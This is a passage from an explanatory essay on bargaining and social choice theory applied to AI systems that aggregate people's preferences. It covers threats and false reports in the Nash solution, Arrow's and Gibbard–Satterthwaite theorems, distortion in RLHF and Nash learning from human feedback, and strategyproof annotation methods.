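A commenter on Diffractor's post defends the harsher fallback. Some theories of rational choice tell agents to choose the best policy in advance and stick to it. An agent that follows such a theory can adopt a policy of going straight in Chicken whenever talks fail, because this policy gets it a better deal. The agent would carry out its threat, so the CoCo value does not rest on an absurd hypothetical.

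The same commenter points out that equilibrium fallbacks give people a reason to change their own preferences. Suppose Bob learns to enjoy spoiling Alice's day and values that at $21. Going to the beach while Alice is there is now worth $101 to Bob, more than the $100 from working at the airport. The fallback is now that both go to the beach, and an equal split of the gain over it raises Bob's payoff from $100 to $140.50, even though Bob still works at the airport and never acts on the spite. The commenter doesn't consider this a very strong objection, since the scheme doesn't seem to reward honest reporting anyway.

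The defence of harsh commitments is convincing for two agents with no authority above them, but if both make such commitments, bargaining fails catastrophically. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, 2024) summarises a result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that agents have individual incentives to avoid such failures if they are transparent enough to each other. Avoiding catastrophe is a more modest goal than making threats unprofitable.

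The defence is weaker for an AI that divides benefits among people, because the AI can make its own commitment. If it announces early that it will ignore threats, nobody can get more from it by building a weapon. But people could still attack each other, so the announcement protects them only if the AI can also prevent attacks. Another commenter suggests basing the fallback on what actually happens when bargaining fails. That would be more realistic, but nobody can observe how an avoided conflict would have ended.

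### Claiming to be less cautious

People can benefit from lying about their preferences even when nobody can hurt anybody. Under the utilitarian sum, they gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel, as Ben did in the chatbot example. Under the Nash solution, multiplying all of one's utilities by a constant has no effect, so the useful lie is about one's attitude to risk.

Suppose the first person's utility from a share x of a good is √x and the second's is 1 − x, with a disagreement point of (0, 0). The first person is risk-averse and would accept a guaranteed quarter of the good instead of a coin toss for all of it. The product of their utilities, √x(1 − x), is largest at x = 1/3. If the first person claims a utility of x instead, the product becomes x(1 − x) and their share rises to 1/2.

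The lie works because the Nash solution depends on percentage changes in utility. Increasing the first person's share by 1 per cent raises their true utility, √x, by about 0.5 per cent but their false utility, x, by 1 per cent, so the lie makes a larger share look more valuable to them.

Kıbrıs uses these utilities in an example about the tariff that a country joining the European Union will charge on EU goods. If each side can claim to be either risk-averse or indifferent to risk, the tariffs are:

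| | EU claims 1 − x | EU claims √(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| Country claims x | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Country claims √x | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The country wants a high tariff and the EU wants a low one. Each does better by claiming to be indifferent to risk, whatever the other claims.

More generally, a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent under both the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, as Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the lie in the example would raise the first person's share from 0.38 to 0.5. Crawford and Varian showed in 1979 that, under the Nash solution, everyone's best strategy is to claim the least risk aversion that their known ranking of outcomes allows. When two people share a single good, both therefore claim to be indifferent to risk, and they split it equally.

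An equal split is not a bad outcome, but the result assumes that nobody may claim to enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, removes this restriction and finds many equilibria. With the same true utilities, the first person's share can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2, and whoever commits to a claim first has the advantage. For example, if the second person commits to a claimed utility of 1 − √x, an honest first person gets only a quarter. The first person can do no better by lying, because a quarter share is worth the same to them as the coin toss that Gómez uses when the two claims are incompatible. A false report that a person cannot take back therefore works much like a threat.

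A designer can't correct for misreported risk preferences by assuming everyone is more cautious than they claim. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risk aversion can be an advantage when an agreement might leave someone worse off than disagreement would. A cautious person then needs better terms to accept the gamble. Osborne describes a different bargaining model in which people may want to appear more risk-averse than they are.

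### Pretending to want the same things

With several goods, people can also lie about which ones they prefer. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a sack of rice and a sack of beans. Ann values all the rice at 3 and all the beans at 1, and Ben values the rice at 1 and the beans at 3. If both are honest, the Nash solution gives Ann the rice and Ben the beans, for a utility of 3 each. If Ann instead claims to value the rice at 1 and the beans at 2.9, she gets all the rice and about a third of the beans, because the rice alone now appears to be worth little to her. Her real utility rises to 3.33 and Ben's falls to 2.02.

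Ann and Ben can both misreport their preferences, and neither has a strategy that is best whatever the other claims. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that some equilibria of this game are still attractive because they essentially give people what they would buy at market prices if everyone had the same income. For example, if Ann and Ben both claim to value rice and beans equally, Ann can still end up with the rice and Ben with the beans.

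Sobel's result does not guarantee a good outcome, because other equilibria exist. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends the result to more people and to public goods, and warns that the outcome after everyone has lied may not be Pareto optimal. An AI could then maximise the Nash product of the reported utilities and still miss a change that everyone would welcome.

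### When an AI observes preferences instead of asking

If an AI learned people's preferences from their behaviour and calculated the bargain itself, nobody would make incompatible demands. False statements would also achieve nothing if the AI ignored what people said. If Ann always bought rice, for example, the AI would infer that she preferred it, even if she claimed to love beans.

If the AI used the CoCo value, people would still be rewarded for being dangerous, because the AI would observe their weapons along with their tastes. Even a strategyproof rule can have this flaw, since nobody has to lie about owning a weapon. Kosoy's recursive disagreement point is meant to avoid the problem by leaving threats out.

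If an AI could observe people's preferences accurately, risk aversion would also reduce a person's share again. In the example with √x, a cautious person who could lie got half of the good, but this AI would give that person a third. People with little to fall back on often have good reason to be cautious, so they might do worse under such an AI than in a negotiation where everyone lies about their preferences.

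Other problems return if people know in advance that the AI is watching, because they can stage their behaviour and may lose little by it compared with what they could gain. Suppose the AI judges attitudes to risk by offering a choice between $49 and a coin toss for $100. Someone who is indifferent to risk takes the toss. A person whose utility is the square root of their winnings values the toss at only $25, so faking indifference to risk by taking it costs them the equivalent of $24. If the AI will later divide a good worth $600,000, raising their share from a third to a half is worth $100,000, enough to pay for thousands of such bets.

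People can also change the facts by building weapons, signing contracts that force them to carry out threats, or cultivating spite as Bob did. Better observation would not prevent any of these from working, because the AI would be observing something real.

If the AI used preferences and a fallback from before anyone knew about the plan, it would prevent most of this, but only once. If it recalculated the bargain every year to keep up with changing wishes, people would have a year to prepare for each new calculation.

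## Which criteria resist exploitation according to social choice theory

Weapons, staged behaviour and false claims all work by changing the information that a criterion uses. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has theorems about which of these changes can affect the result. The theorems show what each criterion must assume about comparing one person's utility with another's. People can usually exploit a criterion where one of these assumptions doesn't hold. None of the theorems identifies a criterion that resists every kind of exploitation.

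### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow published the best known of these theorems in 1950. He wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for society and meets two conditions. Under the weak Pareto principle, society must rank x above y if everyone prefers x to y. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, society's ranking of x against y may depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which society always shares one particular person's strict preferences.

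Majority voting fails because its rankings can be circular, as with the three tuberculosis treatments described earlier. The Borda count avoids this but violates independence. In the earlier example with three chatbot responses, removing C changed the winner from B to A, although nobody preferred C to B.

Nash's bargaining axiom and Arrow's condition are both called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Nash's is weaker because it concerns only the removal of unchosen options. Arrow's condition also forbids using a third outcome as a reference point when ranking two others, and the Nash solution uses the disagreement point in this way.

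Asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem if everyone picks their own units and zero point, as Amartya Sen showed in 1970. When the rule compares x and y, independence lets it use only each person's utilities for those two options. Changing the units and zero point can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order, so a 10 for x and a 9 for y carry no more information than 1,000 and 0. That leaves the rule with only each person's ranking of x and y, which is the case Arrow's theorem covers.

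### Which comparisons lead to which criterion

Comparing utilities between people removes the problem. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) collects the classic results for engineers choosing an objective. Each result assumes weak Pareto and some form of independence, which together mean that the ranking depends only on people's utilities. Each then specifies which changes to those utilities should leave the ranking the same. The main steps are easy to follow with two people if the rule also satisfies anonymity, meaning that swapping the two people's utilities doesn't affect the ranking.

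**Comparable differences lead to the sum.** Suppose a unit of utility means the same for everyone, but each person's zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 2 from the first person's utilities and 1 from the second's turns outcomes with utilities (3, 1) and (2, 2) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which anonymity ranks equally. Because the zero points are arbitrary, the original outcomes must rank equally too. The same argument works for any two outcomes with the same total, and weak Pareto then ranks larger totals above smaller ones. Without anonymity, the result is a weighted sum. Harsanyi reached the same formula by assuming that the machine maximises expected utility, which this argument doesn't require.

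**Comparable levels lead to maximin or leximin.** Suppose one can tell who is better off, but not by how much. Compare (1, 9) with (2, 3). Replacing the 9 with 1,000 keeps all four numbers in the same order, so it cannot change the ranking, and the size of the better-off person's gain cannot matter. The theorem doesn't settle whose utility decides. The "elitist" measure from the start, which always follows the best-off person, also satisfies it. Shilov and colleagues therefore note that maximin needs an extra equity condition. A common one says that if a choice affects only two people, and one is worse off than the other under both options, society should not side against that person. Maximin then follows if tiny changes in utility may never overturn a strict preference, and leximin follows if every change that helps someone and hurts nobody must count as an improvement.

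**Ratios from a fixed zero lead to the Nash product.** Suppose each person's utility has a meaningful zero but an arbitrary unit, so rescaling one person's utilities can't change the ranking. Dividing the first person's utilities by 3 turns (6, 1) and (3, 2) into (2, 1) and (1, 2), which tie under anonymity. Outcomes with the same product of utilities therefore tie. Without anonymity, each person's utility gets its own exponent in the product.

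If the zero point is arbitrary as well, Shilov and colleagues write that no rule satisfies the axioms, though strictly a dictatorship still does. They avoid this result by weakening independence so that the ranking of x and y may also depend on one fixed benchmark outcome, which must be no better for anyone than the others. The rule then ranks outcomes by the product of people's gains over the benchmark. In bargaining, the benchmark is the disagreement point, so the Nash product avoids comparing utility between people only by making its rankings depend on that point.

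When both levels and differences are comparable, the axioms allow many criteria, including the sum, maximin and mixtures of the two. The one-parameter family described earlier needs comparable levels and a fixed zero. Multiplying everyone's utility by 10 never changes which option is best under a criterion in this family, but adding 10 to everyone's utility can, except under the criteria at the family's two ends.

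The division example, where A's utility is 2x and B's is 1 − x, shows how much these assumptions matter. Each row of the table changes the numbers and lists A's optimal share under each criterion.

| Change | Utilitarian sum | Maximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A's utility becomes x/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| A's utility becomes 2x + 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 if the disagreement point moves too, 1/4 if it stays at (0, 0) |
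| Everyone's utility u becomes ln(1 + u) | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.47 |

Expressing A's utility in units four times as large leaves A with nothing under the sum and doubles A's share under maximin. Only the Nash product is unaffected. But only the sum is unaffected when A's zero point moves and the disagreement point doesn't, and only maximin is unaffected by the last change.

Days of life after a transplant have a common unit and a natural zero, so all three criteria at least make sense. Reward scores learned from chatbot comparisons have no common zero, which is why subtracting 4 from one group's scores changed the maximin answer. Whether to compare levels can also be a political decision. Shilov and colleagues give the example of whether a traffic system should prioritize vehicles that have already been delayed. A city that decides to ignore past delays is choosing not to compare levels that it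 could measure.

### What people's choices can reveal

A criterion that makes sense in principle may need information that nobody has collected. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that one comparison per person is then enough to find the option with the largest total utility. But those comparisons don't reveal how widely people's weights are spread around the average, which is needed to apply any criterion concerned with inequality.

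Suppose half of a chatbot's annotators like long responses, the other half like short ones equally strongly, and nobody cares about tone. In a second population, half like a formal tone, half like a casual one equally strongly, and nobody cares about length. A researcher asks each person either "Long and formal or short and casual?" or "Long and casual or short and formal?" Both populations split evenly on both questions, so the researcher can't tell them apart. Confusing them would be harmless if the objective were the sum of utilities, because every possible response has the same total in both populations. But maximin requires a medium length in the first population and a neutral tone in the second.

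Asking each person both questions solves the problem. Each person in the first population chooses the same length twice, while each person in the second chooses the same tone twice. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person, or one in which people also say how strongly they prefer their choice, can identify the entire distribution of weights. Halpern and colleagues add that the two-comparison result requires mild conditions on the population, and that response times, which a developer can record with no extra effort, carry some information about how much people care.

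Asking more questions doesn't help if each one is too narrow. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a task with two goods and two recipients, in which each question asks who should get one of the goods. A person who wants each recipient to get something cannot express that in either answer, because the preference concerns both allocations together. The paper proves that in some such tasks no single comparison reveals an egalitarian preference.

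Full rankings of every option provide more information, and *Optimal Voting* (2026) considers rules that give each option points according to its place in those rankings. If utilities are drawn at random from, for example, a uniform distribution, then as the number of voters grows, the best such rule for maximin is the veto rule, which elects the option that the fewest people rank last. It works because the worst-off person under an option is almost always someone who ranked it last. But rankings don't show how one person's utility compares with another's, so that comparison comes from the assumption about how utilities are distributed. Someone who ranks an excellent option last because the others are even better counts the same as someone who would suffer under it.

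### How much total utility the missing information costs

The sum is also hard to maximise when utility doesn't follow the linear model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) allow any utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s measures how consistent people's choices are. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility that the method achieves.

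They prove that with one comparison per person, even from unlimited numbers of people, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible responses.

An example with s = 5 shows why. Suppose 2.5 per cent of people value response X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority nearly always choose X, but the majority are nearly indifferent and choose the alternative only 51.2 per cent of the time. These tendencies cancel, so every comparison splits evenly and the data don't distinguish X from the other responses, even though X's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other response.

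This loss occurs because the curve that turns utility differences into choice probabilities is steep near zero and flattens as people become nearly certain. A preference a hundred times as strong therefore moves the probability by much less than a hundred times as much. The bound is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope over the whole range.

| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
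|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent annotators therefore make the guarantee worse. Some inconsistency is useful because it shows which preferences are weak.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium, not to the Nash product.) The method trains the language model to produce a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. If majority preferences among three responses form a cycle, the model gives each of them some of the time. Because the mixture wins at least half its comparisons with the best possible policy, its average utility can be lower than that policy's by at most a factor equal to the ratio of the two slopes.

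RLHF does worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with s once the developer limits how far the model may move from the base model. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most people like response C best and slightly prefer A to B, while a tiny minority likes only B. Nearly all comparisons involve C, so the reward model fits those more closely than the rare comparisons between A and B. The minority's strong preference then gives B a slightly higher score than A, although A is far better on average. This would do no harm if the model could answer C, but the base model almost never gives that answer and the limit prevents the model from learning to, so it chooses B. The example requires people to compare responses very different from those the base model usually writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when people compare the base model's usual responses.

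A developer can also avoid part of the problem by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that uses information a chatbot has about its users, such as their settings and saved memories. For every group on a list drawn up in advance, the method matches Gölz and colleagues' bound, measured against the best single policy for that group. The groups may overlap, and each user still supplies only one comparison. With people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Small or unlisted groups remain a problem, as in maximin training. The method also cannot help when the same decision must apply to everyone, as with a law.

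### Losing a unanimous preference in training

Pareto optimality seems like the least that training on human choices should achieve. If everyone prefers one response to another, the reward model should score the preferred response higher. Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that training can fail to meet this requirement when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this failure happens and tests whether more flexible reward models prevent it.

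One of their examples involves only one person. Suppose responses have two features, which the person weights 0.1 and 1. Response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01), so the person's utilities are 0.1, 0 and 0.009. The training software minimises prediction error, but it can only use weights whose squares add up to 1. In the two comparisons that involve A, out of three in total, the responses differ almost entirely in the first feature. The software therefore minimises error by putting nearly all the weight on that feature, which scores C below B even though the person prefers C. With several people, no limit on the weights has to be set in advance, because disagreements between people penalise large weights, which has the same effect.

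Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible models can still fail this way. The failure can occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with simple neural networks of any fixed width if their parameters are bounded. They are concerned with methods that train a model on a few written principles, where each principle acts like a voter. A response could then get a lower reward than another even though it is more helpful and less toxic.

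Changing the data works better. If comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and all differ by the same amount, linear rewards recover Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking. No developer has data that even, so the result is more a reason to balance a dataset than a guarantee. The proofs also show only that the failure can happen, not how often it occurs in commercial training.

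Anyone who controls the candidate responses may be able to exploit the same dependence on data. Halpern and colleagues describe how adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of others, because the Borda count depends on how often each response appears. Giving less weight to responses in crowded regions fixes this, but someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies.

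### Why honest reporting is expensive

All the results so far assume that people answer honestly. A voting rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting their ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, every strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship. Gibbard extended the result in 1977 to rules that do use chance. Any such rule that is strategyproof is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one person's ranking or chooses between two options fixed in advance.

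These theorems concern rankings, but the sum and the Nash product use utilities. Elokda and colleagues cite a 1980 theorem by Aanund Hylland that covers utilities. Even if people report utilities, a strategyproof rule that always selects Pareto optimal outcomes must be a random dictatorship. This result doesn't apply to the voting method for chatbots described earlier, because each question has only two possible answers and people's utilities add up across questions.

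*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an annotator gains by lying when a chatbot is trained with the maximin method. Suppose response A scores 1/2 for clarity and 1/2 for detail, while B scores 3/4 for clarity and 0 for detail. One annotator cares only about clarity, and the other gives each feature a weight of 1/2. Both get a utility of 1/2 from A, while B gives the first annotator 3/4 and the second 3/8, so maximin selects A. If the first annotator claims to dislike detail as much as they like clarity, their apparent utility from A falls to 0. Maximin then selects B, which raises the first annotator's true utility to 3/4.

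One liar can also do great damage when utilities are summed. In another of their examples, every annotator but one wants the same response. The remaining annotator falsely claims to care intensely about a feature that only the other response has and that nobody actually values. This claim outweighs everyone else's preferences, and average utility falls almost to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method, meaning one that prevents such lies, can guarantee more than 1/k of the largest possible total utility. For example, ten people might be choosing a film. Each has a favourite, worth 1 to them, that nobody else enjoys at all, and all ten value another film at 0.99. The shared film gives a total of 9.9, but a random dictatorship never picks it and gets 1. If utilities cannot be negative and everyone has an equal chance of being drawn, a random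 dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the largest possible total on average, because the person drawn gets at least as much from their favourite as from the best option overall. Real disagreements may be milder, as they were in Wojtowicz and colleagues' data.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that sacrifices less welfare when a developer can adjust each feature of the model's answers independently. It estimates every annotator's weights and uses the median weight for each feature, with an allowance for estimation error. Exaggerating a weight that is already above or below the median doesn't move the median, and the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons. They also claim that the result approaches the largest possible total welfare as the number of annotators grows.

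That claim is doubtful, because the proof assumes that the median and mean of a large group are nearly equal, which is false when preferences are skewed. In the college-admissions example, the three annotators' weights for mentioning the Pell Grant were −1, −2 and 5. The mean is positive but the median is −1, so the chatbot would never mention the grant. A million annotators in the same proportions wouldn't change that. The method amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and it protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly annotators favor or oppose a feature, even when they report this truthfully.

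Payments can also remove the incentive to lie. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the system maximises the sum of reported utilities, and each person pays the net loss their report causes everyone else. In the chatbot example, Ben's lie about the grant lowered Cleo's utility by 5 and raised Ana's by 1, so Ben would have to pay 4 to avoid a loss of 2. Because no one can gain by lying under this mechanism, people can report honestly and the system maximises their true total utility.

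But this works only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Elokda and colleagues describe the long resistance to charging drivers to enter Manhattan, partly out of concern for poorer people who depend on their cars. The scheme opened in 2025 with a peak toll of $9 instead of the planned $15. Elokda and colleagues prefer "karma", tokens that people cannot buy or sell. Drivers bid tokens for a fast lane, and the system redistributes the tokens that winners spend among all users. A driver who exaggerates their urgency today has fewer tokens left for when they are really in a hurry. The researchers show that under natural conditions, people acting in their own interest reach the allocation with the largest Nash product of long-run welfare.

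Some researchers instead train neural networks to find rules under which nobody gains by lying. The training penalises the largest gain from lying that the software can find. An and Du warn that the software can miss such gains, so a rule that looked safe during training may fail against somebody who searches harder.

### The criteria against five exploits

In the table, T marks an entry that follows from a theorem or directly from the criterion's definition. C marks an entry that rests on cases, such as the critics who disliked every chatbot answer. A case proves that an exploit can work, but not that it usually will. "Exposed" means the exploit can change the outcome.

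A "hard-to-satisfy person" is someone who gains little or nothing from any available option. Such people can hardly change the sum of utilities because their own utility hardly varies, but the sum is vulnerable to anyone who gains enormously. "Idle threats" are ones that nobody would carry out or that the AI could prevent. If Bob really will destroy something unless he is paid, paying him may produce the largest total, in which case maximizing the sum also rewards his threat.

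Pareto optimality alone resists most of the exploits only because it leaves so much undecided, and any method for choosing among Pareto optimal outcomes has its own weaknesses. Requiring that nobody fall below a baseline makes every problem of false reporting harder to solve. A random dictatorship can leave people worse off than they started, so by Hylland's theorem no strategyproof rule can meet this requirement and also guarantee a Pareto optimal result.

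| Criterion | Rescaling one person's utility | Hard-to-satisfy person | Shifted status quo | Threats | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality alone | resists (T) | resists (T) | resists (T) | resists idle threats (T) | exposed, except under a fixed or random dictatorship (T) |
| Pareto improvements on a baseline | resists (T) | exposed if they prefer the baseline (T) | exposed (T) | exposed if people can do harm before the baseline is set (C) | exposed if the result must also be Pareto optimal (T) |
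| Utilitarian sum | exposed (T) | resists (T) | resists (T) | resists idle threats (T) | exposed (T) |
| Maximin and leximin | exposed (T) | exposed (C) | resists if it compares levels (T), exposed if it compares gains (C) | resists idle threats (T) | exposed (T) |
| Nash product | resists (T) | exposed (C) | exposed (C) | exposed if threats set the disagreement point (C) | exposed (T) |
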